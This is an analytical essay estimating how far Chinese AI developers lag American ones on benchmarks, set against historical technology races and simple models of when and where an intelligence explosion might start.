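In April 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap of about 7.8 points corresponds to a lag of about 6.2 months.

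Comparing release dates gives different estimates of the lag. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6, scored higher, while GPT-5, released more than eight months before it, scored slightly lower. No American model had exactly the same score. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the next model above the follower makes the lag too short, while counting from the next one below makes it too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the leader's scores, as the conversion above does.

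The measured lag also depends on when an open model counts as having caught up. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models averaged 8 points behind the best closed ones, which converts to 6.4 months. Epoch AI calculated a lag of four months from the same scores because it treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

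### Estimates from 2026

Stanford's AI Index gave the smallest estimate of the gap, which Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. The American and British governments have also tested Chinese models themselves. The American results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, starting with its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate for hacking. The largest estimate of a general gap in late 2026 is in Ahmed's (2026) Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

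| Date (2026) | Source | Chinese models | What they did | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford, via Caixin Global | the best available | answered users, who voted | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | the best open-weight models | many public tests | 4 or 6 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4–7 months |
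| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | tests of overall ability | about 6 months |
| by November | Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
| November | Ahmed | Kimi K3.1 Pro | mixed tests | 18 points, up to 9 months |

The GLM models come from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China.

### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford's 2.7 percent figure comes from Arena, formerly LMArena, where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. Expressing that difference as a percentage makes little sense, because the ratings have an arbitrary zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but a 2.7 percent lead would shrink to about 1.6 percent. If the American model was rated about 1,500, it led by about 40 points,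 and voters would have preferred it about 56 percent of the time.

That is a small lead, but voters pick the answer they like, and two models can both please them while differing a lot in ability. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics. Some American models solved nearly 90 percent.

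The measured gap also depends on which tasks are chosen within a single field. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from any of its hacking tests. Barry's estimate also covers only hacking, although Ahmed's article presents it as a general gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

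Developers can also prepare for a test when its questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be teaching to the test, perhaps without meaning to. But many AI companies buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Public scores therefore overstate what all models can do, though Tveit Ihle's results suggest that they overstate Chinese models' abilities more.

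A developer's own claims can make the gap look even smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, which would put it about two months behind at most. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but judged its overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

All of these estimates leave out models that nobody outside the companies that built them can test. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones roughly compares China with the United States, but it misses any models that either side is holding back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could argue for a lag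 of four to seven months, but only by ignoring the Mythos models and going by public release dates. Chinese developers also hold models back. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability.

Finally, the organisations that run the indexes keep changing them. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In November, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The index had become harder in between, which probably explains the lower score. The 18-point gap in November is therefore not comparable with the gaps of the summer.

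Small revisions to models' scores can change the estimated lag by months. When Epoch AI compared the United States and China at the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points behind o3, which OpenAI had released that April. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the gap is 0.8 points. Epoch's comparison counts any gap within one point as a tie, so on the newer scores China had matched o3.

### Which tests bear on AI research?

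An intelligence explosion depends on how good AI systems are at AI research, which few of these tests measure directly. PostTrainBench comes closest. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an AI agent fine-tunes (further trains) four language models, and the resulting models are then tested to see how good they are. But fine-tuning is only part of a researcher's job. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a bigger part and much harder to test.

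Hard mathematics and long tasks are the next best evidence, because a research agent has to solve new problems and work for hours without losing track of the task. Chinese models tend to look weaker in these areas than they do on average. The gap on FrontierMath is large, and GLM-5.2 fell further behind in AISI's long network attacks than in its short tasks. AISI can't say whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan. Only the second problem would also affect research. Interconnects also says that GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of things than the best American models.

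Given this evidence, an American lead of six to ten months seems a better guess than four for AI research in the first half of 2026. Votes on web design are almost no help in estimating it.

Cost is a point in China's favour. On the hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore run about two and a half times as many copies of the Chinese model. The extra copies might make up for some of the difference in ability on routine work, such as running experiments, but they are little help with a problem that none of them can solve.

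*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) suggests that it may be a mistake to wait for one Chinese company to pass the Americans on everything. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, and each could lead in something different, as ByteDance does in video. That seems a fair way to judge an industry, but it is less useful for predicting an intelligence explosion, because being best at video doesn't help a company automate AI research.

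### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, and afterwards

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had released the full version of its reasoning model, o1, only a month earlier, and R1 scored about three points lower on Epoch's index. Investors had not expected a Chinese company to come so close or to give its model away. American shares lost about a trillion dollars, and Nvidia's shares briefly fell 17 percent.

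Chinese developers then fell back somewhat. In November 2025, Moonshot said its Kimi K2 Thinking had beaten GPT-5 by 44.9 percent to 41.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as Mint's *What is Kimi AI?* reported. But on Epoch's index, which covers many more tests, Kimi K2 Thinking was more than four points behind GPT-5, which was already three months old. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

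The gap narrowed again in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times reported that earlier in the year, Chinese developers had doubted that their models would outclass American ones before 2030. Then Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long. Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Both scored 60 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had seen the gap narrow similarly in hacking, where the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

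By late November the American lead looked much bigger. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the index with 65 points, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Ahmed compares that score with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 and suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. He blames export controls, China's immature chip systems and a crackdown on copying.

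Some of the apparent change comes from the harder index. A nine-month gap is also close to what CAISI and Tveit Ihle found in the spring, and not far from Epoch's long-run average. So China may have returned to its usual distance behind after a good summer, and one autumn's results can't show whether it will keep falling further behind.

### Distillation

The copying that Ahmed mentions is distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers can include worked solutions and sequences of actions, such as the steps an agent took to fix a program. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

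Both companies say that Chinese developers distill their models anyway. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

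Ahmed notes that Chinese developers deny distilling American models. During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Accusations are hard to check from outside because a model can come to resemble another by training on public web pages. Account records are better evidence, but the American companies hold them and have a commercial reason to make the accusation. Even if the records are accurate, they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copied answers.

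A model keeps the abilities it gained by copying another model even if the original disappears, and if it can do useful AI research, it doesn't matter how it learned to. But distillation can't easily put the follower ahead, because it requires access to someone else's better model. If an American company kept its best systems for its own research, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy, and their lag might grow just as an intelligence explosion was starting. The relevant lag would then be the one China would have without distillation, which nobody has measured.

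GLM-5.3 is a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on copying the best American models. Few outsiders could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so Chinese developers would have found it hard to distil. Yet Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that it also has strong abilities to build complete cyberattacks without human help. This suggests that Z.ai can do a good deal without copying the best model, though it could have learned from weaker American models that were on sale. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, now works for OpenAI and has little reason to be generous to a competitor, but he has called the Chinese model Kimi genuinely capable, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster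 Than Before*.

### Europe's lag

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores for the French company Mistral, a leading European developer, fit this range. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, while o3 had scored 146.8 the month before. The gap of about 12 points converts to nine and a half months. DeepSeek's R1 was also more than four points ahead of Mistral's model, despite being over three months older. On this evidence, Europe was behind China as well as the United States, but the evidence covers only one European model, and the range of error on its score runs from 124.9 to 136.5.

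Europe's lag would disappear if Gemini counted as European. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and Britain in its comparison of the United States and China. The model scored 154.0 points, ahead of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best model in that comparison. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 lists Gemini 3 Pro as American only. That fits the test of where the developer is based, because Google's managers in California control DeepMind, but some of the people who built the model were working in Europe.

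## Have early leaders in decisive technologies stayed ahead?

A lead of six to ten months, roughly what American AI developers seem to have, would have been ordinary during the Cold War. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six technologies, and estimated how far the slower country was behind:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
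|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

Half of the lags are four months or less and the other half are three years or more, so an average would describe none of them well. Bostrom calls the figures very approximate and says they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. For example, the 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with a Soviet test in 1955. The 1953 test in the table also used fusion but got most of its power from fission, and counting it would cut the lag to nine months. The ICBM row counts missiles in service, which puts the United States first, but the first successful Soviet test came 15 months before the American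 one.

The sample is also narrow. Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, so in every case the slower country was trying hard to catch up. Four of the six technologies depend on large rockets, so a country that can build one of the four can build the others more easily. We can learn little from the table about how long a lead lasts when no one is trying to catch up, or when rivals can't find out how the technology works. China, for example, kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years.

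Bostrom thought that mathematical inventions might be more like AI than industrial ones, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics independently rediscovered these ideas and published them in 1976 and 1978. Comparing AI to mathematical inventions was fair in 2014, but frontier AI now needs enormous data centres, so the industrial cases are more relevant than they seemed then.

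### The atomic bomb

Germany made the scientific breakthrough behind the atomic bomb but gained very little lead from it. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, and he published the result almost immediately despite his worries about the Nazi regime. Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that within about a week of the news getting out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw that fission might sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the evidence in spring 1939, and the German war office set up a secret nuclear project.

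Britain then moved ahead in theory. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The estimate was too low, but it made a bomb seem practical. The British sent a report of their findings to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. By then the United States had been working on the problem for two years and had achieved little. The American effort became serious only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to ask what had happened.

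The Americans made up for the delay with money and labour. They spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. Its managers paid for several methods of making bomb material at once because they didn't know which would work. Even so, Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

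Germany could probably have afforded a bomb too. By Ord's account, it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. He thinks its greater weakness was a shortage of exceptional scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933 emigrated, and many of them helped the British and Americans. The remaining scientists wrongly concluded from faulty measurements that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, so they had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

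The Germans were still competitive in April 1942, when one of their reactor experiments produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did the same. But in June the regime decided against a full-scale bomb programme, because its scientists expected the work to take too long to affect the war and weapons factories needed the materials and workers. Germany was out of the race within four years of Hahn's discovery of fission there, largely because of its government's choices.

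The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. American intelligence had expected it to last longer, but Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages on the bomb. In 1943 the spies told Soviet physicists that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a second bomb material that is much easier to purify. According to Ord, people often estimate that this spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. On that estimate, the American lead would have been five or six years without it. Hiroshima also helped the Soviet Union by proving that an expensive bomb programme would succeed.

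After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States kept a larger stock of warheads until the late 1970s, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb is much easier to copy than an industry that builds thousands. An AI developer may likewise keep part of its lead after its key ideas leak, because rivals would still need the chips to use them. Ord guesses that the ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even if the project were as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

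### Satellites and the missile gap

Nobody had a clear scientific lead in rocketry after the Second World War. The American Robert Goddard had launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, but Germany built the first large ballistic missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union both took home German engineers and hardware in 1945. The Soviet Union decided early to build a very large rocket, partly because it expected the rocket to carry a heavy nuclear warhead. American warheads were getting lighter, so American designers could plan for smaller missiles. The Soviet rocket flew successfully in August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October.

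The first American satellite followed four months later, and the first fully successful American ICBM test came in November 1958. By then, many American officials believed that they faced a "missile gap". In 1958, the Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and possibly as early as 1959. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

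The Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States did but fell behind in deploying them. In 1958 the Soviet government decided not to build a large force of its first, clumsy missiles. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 found that it had four operational ICBMs, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, later wrote that the discovery undermined nearly everything he had assumed about Soviet intentions.

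Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but Americans also treated it as evidence about Soviet production and strategy. They had made a similar mistake in the mid-1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers. It built only 93 of the main type. Such claims are still common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) lists supposed races in space, AI, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles.

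The Soviet Union led in space only briefly. It put the first person in orbit in 1961, ten months before an American orbited the Earth. Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union never sent anyone there. Soviet successes had helped persuade the American government to pay for the Moon programme, and so helped shorten the Soviet lead. Bostrom argues more generally that a public demonstration shows rivals that something is possible and frightens them into trying harder. A laboratory that kept its best system secret would avoid that problem, at least until the news leaked.

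### Memory chips

American researchers made nearly all the early discoveries in semiconductors. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959. In 1970, Intel began selling the first commercially successful dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip, the kind that computers use for working memory. American companies dominated the DRAM market for about ten years.

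Japanese companies overtook American makers of DRAM, a type of memory chip, in the early 1980s. In 1976 Japan's government had organised five rival companies into a joint research programme on manufacturing methods, and Japanese banks provided low-interest loans for new factories. Japanese chips were also better made. In 1980 the computer company Hewlett-Packard reported that the memory chips it bought from Japan failed much less often than those from American suppliers. Prices then collapsed, and in 1985 Intel stopped making DRAM.

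Japan's lead lasted little more than a decade. A 1986 agreement with Washington kept Japanese chip prices up, which made it easier for South Korean companies to enter the market. Japanese companies had designed memory for mainframes that had to run for decades, but buyers increasingly wanted cheap chips for personal computers. Samsung, which had licensed a design from the American company Micron in 1983, kept investing through the slumps and became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. The last big Japanese producer, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

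The United States never regained its old share of the memory chip market, but it regained first place in semiconductors as a whole. According to Japan's economy ministry, Japanese companies had about 50 percent of world chip sales in 1988 and American companies had 37 percent. By 2019, Japan had 10 percent and the United States had 51. American companies had moved into processors and chip design, where software and new ideas mattered more, and many left manufacturing to companies in Taiwan.

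Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1988 would have expected Japan to dominate computing, much as Allison and Schmidt later expected China to pass the United States in AI.

### Solar cells

Solar power is the best recent case of China overtaking Western leaders. Batteries fit less well, because the leaders that China displaced there were Japanese and South Korean. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the United States was the biggest producer until the late 1990s. Later production figures, compiled by the Earth Policy Institute, an American research group, show the lead changing hands twice more. Shares of world solar-cell production, rounded, were:

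| Year | United States | Germany | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27% | 8% | 46% | 1% |
| 2005 | 9% | 19% | 47% | 7% |
| 2010 | 5% | 8% | 9% | 45% |

China became the largest producer of solar cells in 2008. The largest single company making them in 2007 and 2008 was Q-Cells, a German firm that became insolvent in 2012. The International Energy Agency put China's share of the world's solar cell manufacturing capacity at about 85 percent in 2021.

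China did this without leading in the science. Shi Zhengrong, who founded the early Chinese producer Suntech in 2001, had learned the technology at a university in Australia. Chinese companies bought much of their early equipment from European suppliers and sold most of their panels abroad, especially in Germany, where a 2000 law guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. State banks and local governments provided cheap finance. Once the factories were large enough, Chinese costs fell to a level that German and American producers could not match.

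A follower can overtake the leader quickly when it can buy the machines it needs and the cheapest product wins. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, because export controls limit China's access to the best chips and chip-making machines, and the model that wins the most customers may not be the best at research.

### How much the cases prove

These four cases are weak evidence that leaders usually lose, because memory chips and solar cells are famous partly for the lead changing hands, and technologies whose leaders stayed ahead attract less attention. Jet engines are a good example. British and German engineers developed them in the 1930s, and companies in the United States, Britain and France still make nearly all the engines for large airliners. China's own airliner, the C919, entered service with engines from a French-American company. The materials and manufacturing skills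 have proved very hard to copy, even though China's government has spent heavily on the problem for decades.

The cases are more useful for judging how fast a lead can disappear. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first atomic bomb, even with excellent spies, and the United States led in memory chips for about a decade. If an intelligence explosion is a year or two away, these cases suggest that whoever is ahead now is likely to stay ahead, though the satellite race shows that a lead of a few months is less safe. If it is fifteen years away, they give little reason to expect any particular region to lead.

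These examples also weaken the case for using scientific strength to predict where a singularity would begin. Nuclear fission was discovered in Germany, but Germany did not build an atomic bomb. The science behind memory chips and solar cells was largely American, yet other countries came to dominate production. Scientific leadership did help in the short run, since American companies were the first to sell both products. It did not protect a country's lead when rivals had more capital or better factories, or when the country's own government drove its scientists away.

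### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, matters less to a country's power than spreading it through the whole economy. He reasons that these technologies take decades to raise productivity, so an early monopoly is worth less than a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to many uses. He is disputing the "leading sector" theory, which George Modelski and William Thompson set out in the 1990s. It holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and taking the profits before others catch up.

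Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In explaining Britain's rise after 1780, he gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery through many industries than to cotton and steam, the usual explanations. Britain managed that spread because it had so many capable mechanics, though France was at least as strong in formal science. His emphasis on mechanics agrees well with Mokyr's account of British craftsmen.

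Between 1870 and 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes America's rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American companies used to make products such as sewing machines and bicycles. British engineers had invented many of the important machine tools, but American colleges trained more mechanical engineers and taught them more standardized methods, so the techniques spread further there.

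Ding's last case is Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japan did not overtake the United States, even though it led in consumer electronics and, for a time, in memory chips. Under the leading-sector theory, it should have. Ding argues that American companies adopted computers across more of the economy and American universities trained software engineers faster.

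Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990 and its population was ageing, and either could have held it back. American companies were also ahead in processors, operating systems and networking, so a defender of the older theory can say that the United States won the leading sectors that mattered. General-purpose technologies are also much easier to identify in hindsight. In 1985 many serious people thought memory chips were the key to the whole economy.

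AI may also spread faster than the technologies Ding studied. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity partly because owners had to rebuild them around electric motors, whereas a company can start using a new AI model over the internet the day it comes out. Easy access shortens the delay, but some delay remains because people still have to reorganise work around AI.

In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread across the world, or at least across a wartime alliance. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than everyone else combined, and it can usually gain more by selling the technology widely than by hoarding it. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete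 world domination, therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual. KatjaGrace adds that even the inventor of writing probably shouldn't have kept it secret to seize power.

Ding asks who gains power from a technology, which is a different question from who has it first. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco automates its own research and starts an intelligence explosion before most companies have found a use for its models. The explosion would have begun in San Francisco even though the technology had hardly spread. If Chinese factories then put the resulting systems to better use, China could gain more power from the explosion than the United States.

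Adoption is therefore only indirect evidence of where an explosion would start. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, which on Ding's theory may matter a great deal for its power. But this makes China a more likely starting point only to the extent that it brings Chinese AI developers more revenue, useful data or experienced engineers.

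## Would a lead of months decide where an intelligence explosion happens?

A lead of six to ten months could let an American developer start an intelligence explosion first, and it could also let that developer prevent anyone else from having one. Only the first effect bears on where the explosion begins. The second determines how much the location matters, because a Chinese developer that started its own explosion half a year later and then caught up would have lost very little.

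### The odds of starting first

AI developers don't progress at a steady rate, so the one that is ahead today may still arrive second. To turn a lag into a probability, suppose that the leader and the follower will each set off a self-sustaining loop on some unknown date. Let the gap between the two dates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of seven months in the leader's favour. The leader then comes first with probability

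P = Φ(7 ÷ σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gap in months and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the leader is first |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 0.72 |
| 24 months | 0.61 |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how widely such gaps vary. With a standard deviation of a year, a seven-month lead would fall well short of a guarantee, because the follower would still win more than a quarter of the time.

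A person can have little idea when an explosion will happen and still be fairly confident about who would be first, because the leader's chance depends on uncertainty about the gap between the two developers' dates. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of 24 months. If the dates are unrelated, σ, the standard deviation of the gap, is about 34 months and the leader's chance is only 58 percent. If the dates have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the same unsolved problems hold up both developers, σ falls to about 11 months and the leader's chance rises to 74 percent.

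The gap is also harder to predict the further away the explosion is. If the gap follows a random walk, its standard deviation (σ) grows with the square root of time, so a σ of 6 months after one year would grow to 12 months after four years and 24 after sixteen. On that assumption, the three rows of the table describe explosions one, four and sixteen years away.

Sudden jumps would widen the spread further. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Anthropic, with Claude Mythos Preview, made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. A similar jump at a Chinese developer would erase most of the present lag. Outsiders might not see such a jump coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

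### How the lead changes as growth speeds up

Now suppose the leader does start first and the follower stays on the same path, always L months behind. How much more capable the leader is then depends on the law of growth.

If capability grows exponentially and the lag stays fixed, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of six months, that ratio is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8.

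Growth is hyperbolic if capability increases at a rate proportional to its square. The leader's capability is then 1/(kT), where k is a constant and T is the number of months left before the formula reaches infinity. A follower L months behind has T + L months left, so the leader is (T + L)/T times as capable. This ratio is close to 1 while T is much larger than L, and it grows without limit as T approaches zero.

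Under power-law growth, capability rises as a fixed power of the time t since the start. If that power is 2, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (t/(t − L))², where L is the length of the lead. This ratio shrinks towards 1 as t increases.

| Law of growth | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every four months | 2.8 at all times |
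| Hyperbolic | 1.25 with 24 months to go, 2 with 6 months, 7 with 1 month |
| Power law (square of time) | 1.8 after 2 years, 1.2 after 5 years, 1.05 after 20 years |

No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the hyperbolic law has to fail at some point, probably when chips, data or good ideas run short. The follower reaches that point six months after the leader, so a leader with a sevenfold advantage has only a few months to use it.

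The three laws are versions of one equation, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some exponent. An exponent of 2 gives the hyperbolic law, 1 gives the exponential, and ½ gives growth with the square of time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also put the threshold at 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, if computing power and staff stay fixed, progress accelerates by itself when the exponent is above 1 and fizzles out when it is below 1.

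They add that the exponent can change along the way. Suppose an AI model needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing at first, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even reducing that process's computing to zero would only halve the total. Progress would speed up, then stall until someone improved the other process. A follower could catch up during the stall, so a leader may have several short explosions without ever getting far ahead.

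The assumption of a shared path may also be wrong. If the leader doubles its pace and a follower six months behind does not, the lag grows to nine months after one year and fifteen after two. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic makes roughly this case, claiming that the computing power it devotes to using Claude internally is "further strengthening our leadership position", according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A company selling shares has an incentive to make this claim, but a leader would pull further ahead if its rivals couldn't automate their research at the same rate.

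### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

AI models already do much of the work at the leading American developers. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such ratings and that AI systems may end up grading AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

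OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern. By mid-August, the company's research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But of the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

These figures measure activity, and activity can grow enormously while progress barely speeds up. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only five times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for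 human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

The pace of progress is better evidence. In a public report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a best estimate slightly under twofold and called a higher figure plausible.

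An outside check followed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

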